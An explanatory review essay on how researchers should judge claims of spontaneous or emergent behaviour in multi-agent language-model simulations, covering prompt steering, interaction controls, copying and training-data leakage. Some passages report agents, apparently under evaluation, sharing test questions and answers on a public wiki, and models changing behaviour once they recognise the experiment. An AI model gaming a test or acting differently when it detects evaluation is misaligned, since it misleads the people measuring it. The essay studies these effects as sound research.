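| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or characters | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, rather than to figures from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry what they have learned from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't steer agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% |
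| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about real people | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle and only 14 clearly satisfied all six. The rest left out too much information to be judged. The percentages in the table exclude missing information. Zhou and colleagues regard them as upper bounds because they suspect, reasonably, that researchers who don't publish their prompts are no more careful than those who do.

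The 91.1% includes even studies with perfectly neutral prompts if the researchers compared their results with a mathematical model instead of with people, so it should not be read as the share of studies whose findings are artefacts. Only Minimal-Control and Unawareness directly concern whether somebody asked for the behaviour.

To check Minimal-Control, Zhou and colleagues gave six current models each study's prompts and goal and asked whether any instruction steered agents towards that goal. On average the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. The compliance rate in the table comes from a slightly different rule, under which a study fails if at least three of the six models flag it.

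Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations from 20 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p<sub>e</sub>* the share that chance would produce, then

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

The mean kappa was 0.49, which is moderate agreement at best. If a model and the human reviewers each flagged half of the prompts, this kappa would mean they agreed on about 75% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Still, the two models closest to the human reviewers, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 (both 0.61), flagged 45% and 52% of the prompts, so "roughly half" is probably a fair description of the field. A single model's verdict on a single study is much less reliable. The models also tended to flag personality traits that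 the human reviewers thought acceptable, which would raise the estimate.

A flag doesn't prove that the instruction made any difference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the most accurate check would be to remove sentences and rerun the simulation, which nobody could do for 576 studies.

Compliance with Minimal-Control varied widely by type of study. Only 5.9% of studies of persuasion and debate complied, as did 13.3% of studies built on games with hidden roles, where the rules give some players a secret and a reason to lie. Among studies of how norms, institutions and culture arise, 60% complied. So did 37.5% of studies of open-ended agent societies, but that is only three studies out of eight.

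To test Unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed each model the original instructions, then told it to forget them and name the social phenomenon under study. The models named it correctly in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 had done so in 50.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That's plausible, but the older models were tested on a different and much smaller set of studies, so some of the rise may come from the change in studies. Running the older models on the new set would show how much.

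The question also implies that there is an experiment to recognise. The audit therefore measured whether a model can recognise the experiment when prompted (a capability), not how often it does so unprompted while playing a villager or a voter (a propensity). That rate could be much lower.

### Five reproductions

Zhou and colleagues reran five published experiments to see what difference their principles made. They picked papers that had released complete code, claimed a resemblance to human behaviour and broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness. This is a reasonable way to test whether such violations can matter, but not to estimate how many of the 576 studies would fail. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

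The fake-news experiment is the cleanest of the five because the only change was deleting a passage from the prompt. Thirty agents, two of them seeded with a false story, discussed it with one another and updated their opinions over 20 rounds. The original prompt included a statement that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and an instruction to "demonstrate a similar tendency", favouring information that fitted the agents' existing beliefs. At the end, 56.1% of agents believed the story when the prompt included this passage, compared with 32.8% when it didn't. Both figures are averages over 18 runs, three for each of six stories.

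Zhou and colleagues tried the other two tests as well. In the reversed version, they told agents to favour information that contradicted their beliefs, and the agents with no instruction behaved more like these than like the original ones. When they paraphrased the prompts, deleting the passage still lowered belief by 16.1 points, compared with 23.3 before. The effect therefore isn't just a quirk of wording. (The published statistics for the 23.3-point gap contain a slip, since a *t* value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom implies a *P* value below 0.001 rather than the stated 0.011. The difference is significant either way.)

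According to the paper, belief convergence "largely collapsed" without the instruction. That wording is a bit strong. Two agents out of 30 is 6.7%, so an average of 32.8% at the end means the story still spread quite well among agents that nobody had told to be biased.

The deletion test establishes that the passage mattered, but not why it worked as it did. Most agents did not start with the false belief, so confirmation bias should, if anything, have made them harder to persuade. Instead, they repeated the instruction in their reasoning and endorsed the story. Without the instruction, they often called for independent verification.

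Another deletion test used the telephone game. Fifteen agents in a chain passed on a message in their own words, and the original prompt asked them to do this "as accurately as possible". When Zhou and colleagues cut that phrase, the message drifted away from the original faster (100 chains for each version). They found no significant difference between cutting the phrase and asking for a message "as inaccurately as possible", but this doesn't show that the two are equivalent. The published coefficient for this comparison is larger than the one for cutting the phrase (0.044 against 0.011), though less certain. Including the phrase is also defensible, since people who play the telephone game usually try to get the message right.

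The other three reproductions changed much more than a phrase, which makes them harder to interpret. One concerned social balance theory, which predicts that people avoid certain triangles of relationships, such as being friends with two people who are enemies. The original prompt told each of three agents who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. Agents frequently cited the theory in their reasoning, which is better evidence of recognition than the audit's quiz because it comes from the experiment itself.

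In the new version, the agents had personalities, worked out one another's relationships from a group conversation and wrote their opinions freely. Software then scored the opinions as positive or negative. The share of balanced triangles fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, with 640 runs of each version.

Zhou and colleagues then made each change separately. Interaction had almost no effect, Profile lowered the share by 14 points, and Unawareness lowered it by 26. But Unawareness hid the relationships as well as the theory, and an agent that doesn't know its two friends are enemies has no reason to drop either of them, even if it has heard of social balance. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents that befriended two enemies typically remarked on the conflict and kept both friends.

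The herd-effect experiment tested whether a model abandons its answer to a multiple-choice question when others disagree. The original prompt listed the other agents' answers. In the new version, the agent had to infer its peers' opinions from a conversation with them. Over 2,152 questions, the odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high with the list as with the conversation, where herding disappeared in some configurations. The new version still involved steering, because Zhou and colleagues had to instruct the peers to favour a particular answer. This means the researchers produced the peers' agreement, but the experiment is still a fair test of whether the target agent herds.

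In the original network-growth experiment, agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends from a list that showed how many friends each member already had. A few members became extremely popular, and the friend counts fitted a power law, meaning the share of members with *k* friends was roughly proportional to *k*<sup>−α</sup>. Showing the counts would seem to encourage agents to pick popular members, but the result still held when Zhou and colleagues removed them and had every newcomer chat with all the existing members instead.

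The new networks, with 300 agents in each of five runs, were again compatible with a power law. The exponent α was 2.13, against 1.90 with the counts, a difference well within the margin of error. Paraphrasing the prompts didn't change the conclusion. The two designs may not produce identical networks, since the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.84. But the uneven popularity didn't depend on showing agents the counts, so their presence in the original prompt isn't a reason to dismiss the finding.

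According to the abstract, reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" when researchers follow the principles. A safer conclusion from these five experiments is that four effects weakened and one held up.

### Whether it matters that a model recognises the experiment

The audit's recognition rate would be alarming if models always behaved differently once they knew what an experiment was about. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether they do, using Asch's conformity study, in which a person judges the lengths of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. Five scripted agents gave the wrong answers, so this wasn't a free exchange between models. When the system prompt presented the exercise as a routine group task, the three models tested almost never went along with the group.

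Bose then named the Asch experiment in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave the group's answer in 83.3% of 120 trials, up from zero. In these responses it stated the correct length and then sided with the group anyway. For a model trained on text about Asch, the name alone describes the expected behaviour, yet the other two models, both Llama, still hardly ever conformed.

Recognition may therefore affect some models greatly and others not at all, so the audit's 65.2% is not a count of spoiled studies. Only a comparison like Bose's can show whether recognition changed a given model's behaviour. Even that comparison is incomplete, because Bose supplied the name, whereas a model in an ordinary study would have to work it out. Whether models could do so is also at issue in the dispute over the naming game, and the answer depends on their training data.

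### Every agent needs some prompt

An agent without a task or a setting has nothing to do, so a sceptic who treats every instruction as contamination will never accept any behaviour as spontaneous. In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) describe this as a dilemma for modellers, who have to intervene in the agents' conversations but may make their output less spontaneous by doing so.

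A minimal prompt doesn't remove outside influence, because training has already given the model habits. *Interaction Theater* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which agents kept converging on the scientifically accurate view, and the researchers had to engineer the prompts to make them disagree as people do. The convergence was less prompted than the disagreement, but it may have come more from the model's training than from the agents' interaction.

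A sparse prompt can also mislead because the model fills in whatever is missing. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at various prices, without telling it that they were varying the price on purpose. When they had the model fill in details of the scene, it tended to give an expensive product a higher past price and expensive competitors. As the price rose, the model's demand increased before it fell, whereas a survey of about 1,000 people found that fewer wanted to buy at higher prices.

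Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experimental design, which is close to the opposite of Unawareness. Doing so improved the predictions of every model they tested. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a trade-off, because a model that doesn't know the design may miss the point of the change, while one that does may focus too much on artefacts of the set-up. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lists context-rich prompts as a promising way to simulate people more accurately.

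The disagreement mostly comes from different aims. Someone who wants to predict human shoppers should use whatever prompt predicts them best. Revealing the design would undermine a claim of spontaneity, since telling two chatbots that the study is about shorthand is nearly the same as asking them to use one. But the warning about sparse prompts applies to both aims. Two chatbots given hardly any instructions may respond as if they were in a science-fiction story, which would naturally lead to a dramatic exchange about their inner lives.

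A workable definition of "unprompted" is therefore that nothing in the prompt favoured the behaviour over the obvious alternatives; the word can't mean that there was no prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues separate open-ended simulations from those with assigned roles. Under this definition, a study can sometimes assign a role or persona and still claim that a behaviour was spontaneous, because the role undermines that claim only if the behaviour is part of the role.

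Zhou and colleagues give the example of a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Making most of the agents highly selfish would spoil a study of how groups generally play the game, but it suits a study of how selfish players behave. Similarly, a study of anchoring (the tendency to stick close to the first number one sees) has to show its agents a number, but shouldn't tell them to pay attention to it. Zhou and colleagues also exempt studies of groups of machines that make no comparison with human society, so a report on two chatbots needn't give them varied life stories or match their behaviour to human data. If the report claims that nobody asked for the behaviour, though, the reasons for avoiding steering still apply.

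Personas are hardest to judge when they are nearly instructions. Bose gave some agents a single sentence describing them as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. In the version that named the Asch experiment, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46.2%. Telling an agent that it values harmony "highly" is close to telling it to agree, so the result is weak evidence that agreeable agents conform. Bose treats it as an effect of the sentence rather than of a personality. Varied personalities with no particular connection to the outcome are much less of a problem.

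Researchers can check whether their own prompts ask for the behaviour before they start. In a simulation of AI providers and regulators, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the investigators kept the words "gaming", "Goodhart" and "exploitability" out of every agent's prompt, so that nothing would hint at cheating on evaluations. They also didn't tell the simulated providers about the regulators' interventions, leaving them to notice the effects. Searching for such words is quick and worth doing, but it only catches behaviour that the prompt names. In the shorthand study, a search for "abbreviation" would miss the line that deducts a point for every word.

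## Interaction: whether the behaviour arises between the models

Even if no person invented a shorthand or asked for it in a prompt, the conversation may not have caused it, since a model doing the same repetitive task alone might also start abbreviating. To claim that the shorthand arose from the interaction, a researcher has to show that a model would not have developed it without a partner.

### Three uses of "emergent"

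People who write about AI use "emergent" in at least three ways. One meaning is a group pattern that arises from many local interactions. Starlings form a flock, for example, because each bird follows a few neighbours. A vocabulary shared by a thousand agents could develop this way from many two-agent exchanges.

"Emergent" can also describe an ability that appears as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models scored near zero and large ones suddenly did well. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The score is then *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap.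 This debate was about single models of different sizes, so neither side's evidence helps establish whether a shorthand between two chatbots depends on their interaction.

Often "emergent" just means surprising. That depends on what the observer expected, and no further experiment on the models can settle it.

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions, but in practice someone has to run the system to discover it. It is strongly emergent if it couldn't be deduced even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Experiments on chatbots can't establish strong emergence, because a failure to deduce something may only reflect the investigator's ignorance. Besides, anyone with the models' weights, the prompts and the random numbers could in principle recompute every token. However, an experiment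 can test whether a pattern disappears when the models stop interacting.

### Two controls

In a conversation, each model receives text from a partner, but it also writes thousands of words of its own, which fill its context and keep returning it to the same task. Researchers need two controls to separate these influences.

In a no-interaction control, the agents start with the same instructions and the researcher measures them at the same points, but they don't talk. Comparing them with agents that did talk gives the total effect of the conversation. In a solo control, each model generates the same amount of text without a partner. The difference between the pairs and the solo models is the partner's contribution.

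Suppose a fresh model describes an object in 12 words. After thirty rounds, it uses 7 words if it has worked alone and 5 if it has worked with a partner. Compared with the fresh model, which is the no-interaction control, the conversation appears to save 7 words. But a model working alone also saves 5 words, so the partner accounts for only 2 of the 7.

The solo control is only useful if a lone model could have shown the behaviour. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had seven different models plan projects in a group chat and used two other models to label the messages. In groups, 64.3% of messages showed at least one of five traits, such as leading or agreeing, compared with 4.2% when each model was alone. Leading and agreeing fell to zero, which El Kandoussi takes as confirmation that the behaviour emerges from interaction. But a lone model has nobody to agree with,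 so the zeros are weak evidence of this. Technical content is a better measure because a lone model can produce it, and it fell from 39% of messages in groups to 4% when the models were alone.

El Kandoussi also found that interaction alone didn't make the models behave differently from one another. The system prompt had two lines, one giving the model a nickname in a group chat and one listing the other members. With this prompt, the average similarity between the models' profiles was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same mix of traits. With an empty system prompt, the models still talked to each other, but the similarity rose to 0.89. Removing only the nickname or only the list made no significant difference, so a deletion test here has to remove both lines.

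Agreement between partners can also be misleading. If two models start with opposite opinions and end up close together, they may have persuaded each other, or both may have drifted back to the answer the model gives by default. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate these explanations. They assigned two copies of a model opinions between −2 and +2 and had them argue for five rounds. In simplified form, they modelled the change in agent *i*'s opinion after each round as

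Δ*x<sub>i</sub>* = α(*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*) + β(*b* − *x<sub>i</sub>*),

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the partner's opinion, *b* is the model's default, and α and β are the strengths of the two pulls. (The full model includes two more biases and lets all the effects fade over time.)

If the agents start at +2 and −2, a partner effect of α = 0.25 with no default pull moves them to +1 and −1. A default pull of β = 0.5 towards zero with no partner effect gives the same result. Starting both agents at +2 would distinguish the two effects, because the partner effect would leave them at +2 and the default pull would move both to +1.

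Brockers and colleagues varied the starting opinions and found that most of the six models they tested were influenced more by their own default opinion than by their partner. Most of these models were small or old, so this may not hold for current ones. A similar doubt applies to collective bias in the naming game, where agents try to pick the same name as a partner and whole groups come to favour particular names.

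### The clone experiment

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) used both controls in the same experiment. Its test, SocCogEval, appeared in November 2026. Each run has eight copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and settings. The copies differ at most in a private brief.

In the Greenfield scenario, a committee has $10 million to divide among areas such as education and healthcare. One brief presents data on education and the other on wellbeing and green space. In the Riverton scenario, a company has $5 million to spend on adapting to AI. One brief emphasises efficiency and the other the workforce.

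In the main condition, the agents formed two separate groups of four, one for each brief. In each of 30 rounds, they paired off within their group for six-message conversations. Software extracted notes from each conversation and stored them in a structured memory.

| Condition | Private briefs | Activity | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | Same brief for everyone | 30 rounds, any two agents may meet | 7 |
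| Social interaction | Two different briefs | 30 rounds within separate groups | 8 |
| Interaction without briefs | None | 30 rounds within separate groups | 5 |
| Briefs only | Two different briefs | None | 5 |
| Neither | None | None | 3 |
| Solo generation | Two different briefs | 30 rounds of private reasoning | 5 |

All the agents filled in a personality questionnaire at the beginning and end. It had ten items, two for each of five traits, with answers from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues chose it because it has nothing to do with budgets, so any change in the answers would be more than a change of mind about the spending. They measured each agent's drift as the sum of the absolute changes in the five trait scores:

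*d* = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> |*s<sub>f</sub>*<sup>after</sup> − *s<sub>f</sub>*<sup>before</sup>|.

One Riverton agent, for example, fell from 3.5 to 2.5 on extraversion and from 4.0 to 3.5 on agreeableness, and its other scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1.5. Averaging over the eight agents gives one drift score per run.

| Difference in mean drift | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction minus briefs only | 0.917 (*p* = 0.0008) | 0.912 (*p* = 0.0039) |
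| Solo generation minus briefs only | 0.688 (*p* = 0.016) | 0.713 (*p* = 0.008) |
| Social interaction minus solo generation | 0.230 (*p* = 0.14) | 0.200 (*p* = 0.39) |
| Social interaction minus neither | 0.492 (*p* = 0.030) | 0.646 (*p* = 0.055) |

The *p* values come from trying every possible way of assigning the runs to the two conditions. Thirteen runs can be split into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways. In Greenfield, all eight social runs drifted more than any of the five with briefs only, so no other split gives as large a difference. The *p* value is therefore 1/1,287, or 0.0008.

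Thirty rounds of conversation changed the answers by about 0.18 points per trait more than doing nothing did, but solo generation reproduced about three quarters of that increase. The remaining difference between social and solo runs wasn't statistically significant in either scenario. Combining the two scenarios with Stouffer's method gives a *p* value of about 0.10.

This doesn't show that partners had no effect. The 95% interval for their contribution runs from −0.03 to 0.48 in Greenfield and from −0.10 to 0.51 in Riverton, so partners could account for none of the total effect or around half of it. The solo control may also have been too strong, because its prompts to reconsider reasoning from another angle and resolve a tension or uncertainty may unsettle a model more than an ordinary monologue would. If so, the comparison understates what partners contributed. Zheng and colleagues matched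 the number of model calls but couldn't match the number of tokens because they hadn't saved those counts for the social runs.

The difference between the social runs and the no-interaction control also depends on which control is used. Agents with neither briefs nor conversations drifted more than agents with briefs only, so the social runs differ less from them. The agents with neither had no new experiences, and their answers changed only because the model samples at random. Briefs seem to have made the answers steadier, though there were only three runs without them.

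To remove this randomness, Zheng and colleagues gave the questionnaire again at a temperature of zero. The difference between the social-interaction and briefs-only conditions rose to 1.227 in Greenfield and 1.094 in Riverton. This rules out random sampling as the explanation for the main result. The repeat can't isolate the partner's contribution, however, because it left out the solo agents.

The experiment has clearer evidence of a partner effect in the agents' wording. Every five rounds, Zheng and colleagues asked the agents about their beliefs and measured how much vocabulary they shared within and between groups. In Greenfield, the gap between within-group and between-group overlap grew from 0.059 to 0.087 in the social runs but stayed flat in the solo runs (0.026 to 0.024). Riverton showed a similar contrast. The analysis was descriptive and done after the experiment, but it is plausible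 that agents pick up phrases from the partners they talk to. A solo control in the shorthand study might likewise show that models abbreviate without a partner but settle on the same abbreviations only when they have a partner.

The title's claim about "replicate independence" needs different evidence, because agents can all drift a long way without becoming more similar to others in the same run. Zheng and colleagues estimated this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is near zero when agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs. In Greenfield it was −0.079 with interaction and 0.129 without, and in Riverton 0.034 with and 0.043 without. Agents that never interact can't influence each other, so the 0.129 is probably noise. These estimates don't show that interaction made agents dependent on each other. It still makes sense to count each interacting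 group as one observation, since its members share a history.

The effect of conversation varied widely among other models. In tests with eight social runs and five briefs-only runs, conversation raised drift in Greenfield by 1.645 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but by only 0.112 for GPT-4.1-mini. Zheng and colleagues ran the solo control only on Qwen3-122B, so it is unknown how much of these increases came from having a partner.

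### Agents on a public wiki

Outside the laboratory there is often no control condition, and researchers have to work from whatever record survives. One unusually good record is from June 2026, when thousands of agents used a small public wiki to help each other with a timed test.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) attributes the agents to OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) more cautiously calls them "believed to be OpenAI's" and reports that volunteers were finding more such sites. Each agent had to look up a figure on a public statistics website, wait, and then answer a variation of the same question, for five or six rounds. Agents that were further along posted their questions and answers on the wiki so that others could prepare. Nobody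 had asked them to cooperate, and they retained nothing after the test.

Between 24 May and 22 June, the agents made 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. De Marzo and colleagues focused on the 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test. The wiki had no index, so agents could find existing pages only by guessing their names or checking the list of recent edits. This let the researchers reconstruct what was on display before each edit, though not what the agent read.

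They tested whether agents choose an option about as often as it appears in what they can see. When agents added to an existing page that was new to them, they chose a page with 20 of the last 100 edits about a fifth of the time. Usernames followed the same pattern. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers also used it.

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues looked at 17 pairs of alternatives, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round. They modelled the probability that an agent writes form A as

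*P*(A) = μ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)ρ,

where ρ is the share of form A already on the page, and μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities of writing each form without seeing it there. If these are 5% and 4% and the page uses "R4" 80% of the time, the next agent writes "R4" with a probability of about 78%. When the page and the recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

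De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that do nothing but copy in this way. In the simulation of page choice, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten usernames, close to the 9.7% on the real wiki. Its only setting was the observed rate at which agents created new pages. The simulation of usernames produced 252 distinct name parts, close to the real 256, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen its innovation rate partly to match the real number.

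If the agents really were copying, their repeated copying produced two good examples of group patterns that arise from local interactions. Each edit puts a page back at the top of the list, where more agents see it, so a few pages become crowded without being better than the rest. Each page also develops its own consistent style. Copying alone isn't a group phenomenon, since a single agent might just as easily copy a page written by a person.

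Shared questions could explain some of the evidence without any copying. Agents with the same question often arrived at about the same time. If each one went to the page about its own question, busy pages would attract newcomers in proportion to their recent edits, even if no agent copied another. "OECD" became a popular part of usernames on 20 June, but the OECD was also a source of test questions, so agents may have chosen it independently. This explanation works less well for generic name parts such as "Scout", and hardly at all for the choice between "R4" and "#4", which has no obvious connection to the question. The wording data are therefore the best evidence of copying. Researchers could test for copying directly by rebuilding the wiki and randomly assigning "R4" or "#4" to each page.

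Laboratory studies of similar behaviour make the copying explanation for the wiki more plausible. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment by De Marzo and other researchers in which every agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. Most of the ten models tended to switch to the more popular option, though the prompt never told them to. Groups of Llama 3 70B could reach agreement only with up to about 30 agents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still managed it with 1,000. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that language-model agents copied more than people did, and that their copying had little to do with how much it helped them.

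### A false sign of coordination

A second analysis of the wiki shows how easily the design of a statistical test can by itself produce evidence of coordination. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance would predict. Murtuza counted these pairs of edits, shuffled the usernames among the edits 2,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled data gave a count at least as high.

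The first attempt gave a *p* value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. But Murtuza's code had removed every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, so shuffling could only lower the count of such pairs. The result would have been "significant" whatever the agents had done. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the observed count equalled the total number of pairs.

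In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6%) were by different agents. This was significantly fewer than chance would predict, mostly because agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. The messages plainly show cooperation, and this result isn't evidence against it. The test also had little room to detect coordination, because with 606 similarly active agents, random shuffling would make well over 99% of pairs come from different agents, and the real figure could hardly have exceeded that.

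### Whether the group does more than its members

Some researchers have tried to measure emergence directly from records of what a group did. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a group's behaviour counts as emergent only if its members jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. They call this joint information synergy.

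Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and the outcome of interest is whether the coins match. Either coin alone reveals nothing about the outcome, but together they determine it, so the information is entirely synergistic. If the outcome is instead a number that both agents have written down, either agent's note is enough, and the information is redundant. For two agents *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> and an outcome *Y*, the total information divides into four parts:

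*I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*<sub>1</sub> + unique to *X*<sub>2</sub> + synergistic.

The number of parts grows so fast with the number of agents that the full calculation becomes impractical for six or more. One of the shortcuts that Riedl and Rosas describe compares how well the group's current result predicts its next one with how well the individual contributions do:

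Ψ = *I*(*V<sub>t</sub>*; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub>; *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

Here *V* is the group's result, *X<sub>k</sub>* is agent *k*'s contribution, and *I* is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. A positive Ψ is a sign of synergy.

A very simple system can have a positive Ψ. Suppose three agents each choose "high" or "low", learn only what the majority chose, and then go against it 60% of the time. Their Ψ is about 0.013 bits, even though they exchange no messages and make no plans. If they go against the majority 75% of the time, Ψ drops to about −0.038 bits. The agents now respond more strongly to the group, but their choices also share more information, which the formula subtracts several times. A negative Ψ therefore doesn't rule out interaction.

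Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the test to groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents never communicated and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Riedl ran the task 200 times with each of three prompts: a plain one, one that gave each agent a persona, and one that added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

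Only about 3.5% of individual runs had a *p* value below 0.05 on the Ψ test, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. When Riedl combined the *p* values of all the runs, however, the result was below 10<sup>−16</sup>. This can happen if many runs lean slightly towards synergy, or if a few have extremely small *p* values. A separate test supports the first explanation, since the typical score was above zero with all three prompts after corrections for bias and trends over time. Riedl's result is therefore evidence of a small tendency towards synergy across hundreds of runs, which the same test would probably have missed in a study of five runs.

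Groups succeeded at similar rates under all three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups that had both did better. Riedl didn't test whether ten agents outperform one, and cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thinking.

These tests are hard to apply to the shorthand study. The researcher would have to turn each message into a number, such as its length, and choose what counts as the group's result. Different choices could lead to different conclusions. Estimates of information also tend to be too high when there is little data, so a handful of short conversations could show synergy where there is none. For a small study, a solo control on the same twenty objects is easier to run and much easier to interpret.

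## Training data: whether the models already knew the pattern

A behaviour that is new to a researcher may already be described in the models' training data. Suppose the two chatbots shorten "the red cup with the broken handle" to "red broken", but only when they have a partner. Even if the researcher has never seen this before, the training data almost certainly includes psychologists' accounts of people who shortened their descriptions in much the same task.

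Everything a language model does depends on its training, so the claim that a behaviour was not copied cannot mean that training played no part in it. The English words in the shorthand came from training, as did the ability to tell that two words are enough, but neither fact counts against the claim. The threat to the claim is training-data leakage, where a result appears because the model's training data included the experiment or its known outcome.

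Leakage is easier to detect in a test with an answer key. If a model may have memorised a maths problem, an investigator can search the training text for it, change its numbers, or write new problems after training has ended. If the new numbers change the right answer from 42 to 56 and the model still answers 42, it has probably memorised the original answer.

A social experiment has no right answer that researchers could change to test for memorisation. Researchers often count it as a success when models behave as people did, but a model trained on descriptions of those people might behave the same way. One textbook sentence about how such groups usually end up could be enough, even if the exact prompt wasn't in the training data. Rewording the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge, and most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it.

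### The naming game

The most detailed dispute about leakage concerns *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which the City St George's press release called "first-of-its-kind". In the study, groups of models played the naming game, in which pairs of players try to choose the same name for something. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

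A typical group had 24 copies of one model. For each interaction, software picked two at random and showed each a list of ten letters, shuffled separately for each agent. If both chose the same letter, each gained 100 points. If they chose different letters, each lost 50. The prompt also listed the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the payoffs.

The prompt described 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentioned a larger group. The researchers therefore rewarded agreement within a pair but did not request or reward agreement across the group.

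Whole groups still came to use a single letter, whether the agents ran on Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 or on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 2 took the longest. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also converged.

The second result was collective bias, in which groups favoured some names even when single agents did not. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with two names, Q and M. They asked agents with empty memories to choose between them thousands of times, then ran 40 groups of each model.

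The third result concerned committed minorities. The researchers started with a group that fully agreed on one name, added agents that always played the other, and looked for the smallest minority that could convert everyone else.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Minority needed to overturn M | Minority needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
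| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

(The published count of Llama 2's first choices of Q is 4,090, but the sample size and *p* value fit 4,990.)

The evidence for collective bias is very strong for the three Llama models. Llama 3 is the most striking case, because its single agents leaned slightly towards Q, if anything, yet every group ended on M. The evidence for Claude is weak. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Claude's minorities were also equally effective in both directions. With the letters F and J, 24 of 40 Llama 3 groups settled on F. This could easily be chance, though Flint Ashery and colleagues count it as collective bias too.

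### A short game by hand

The researchers also measured how often Llama 3.1 chose each letter after particular histories, so we can trace a small example game. Suppose four agents, A to D, each play once per round. In round 1 they have no history, and by chance A picks Q while the others pick M. The table shows their most likely choices after that.

| Round | Pair | Choices | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
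| 1 | A and B | Q and M | −50 |
| 1 | C and D | M and M | +100 |
| 2 | A and C | M (95%) and M (99%) | +100 |
| 2 | B and D | Q (99.5%) and M (99%) | −50 |
| 3 | A and D | M (nearly 100%) and Q (84%) | −50 |
| 3 | B and C | M (85%) and M (99.9%) | +100 |

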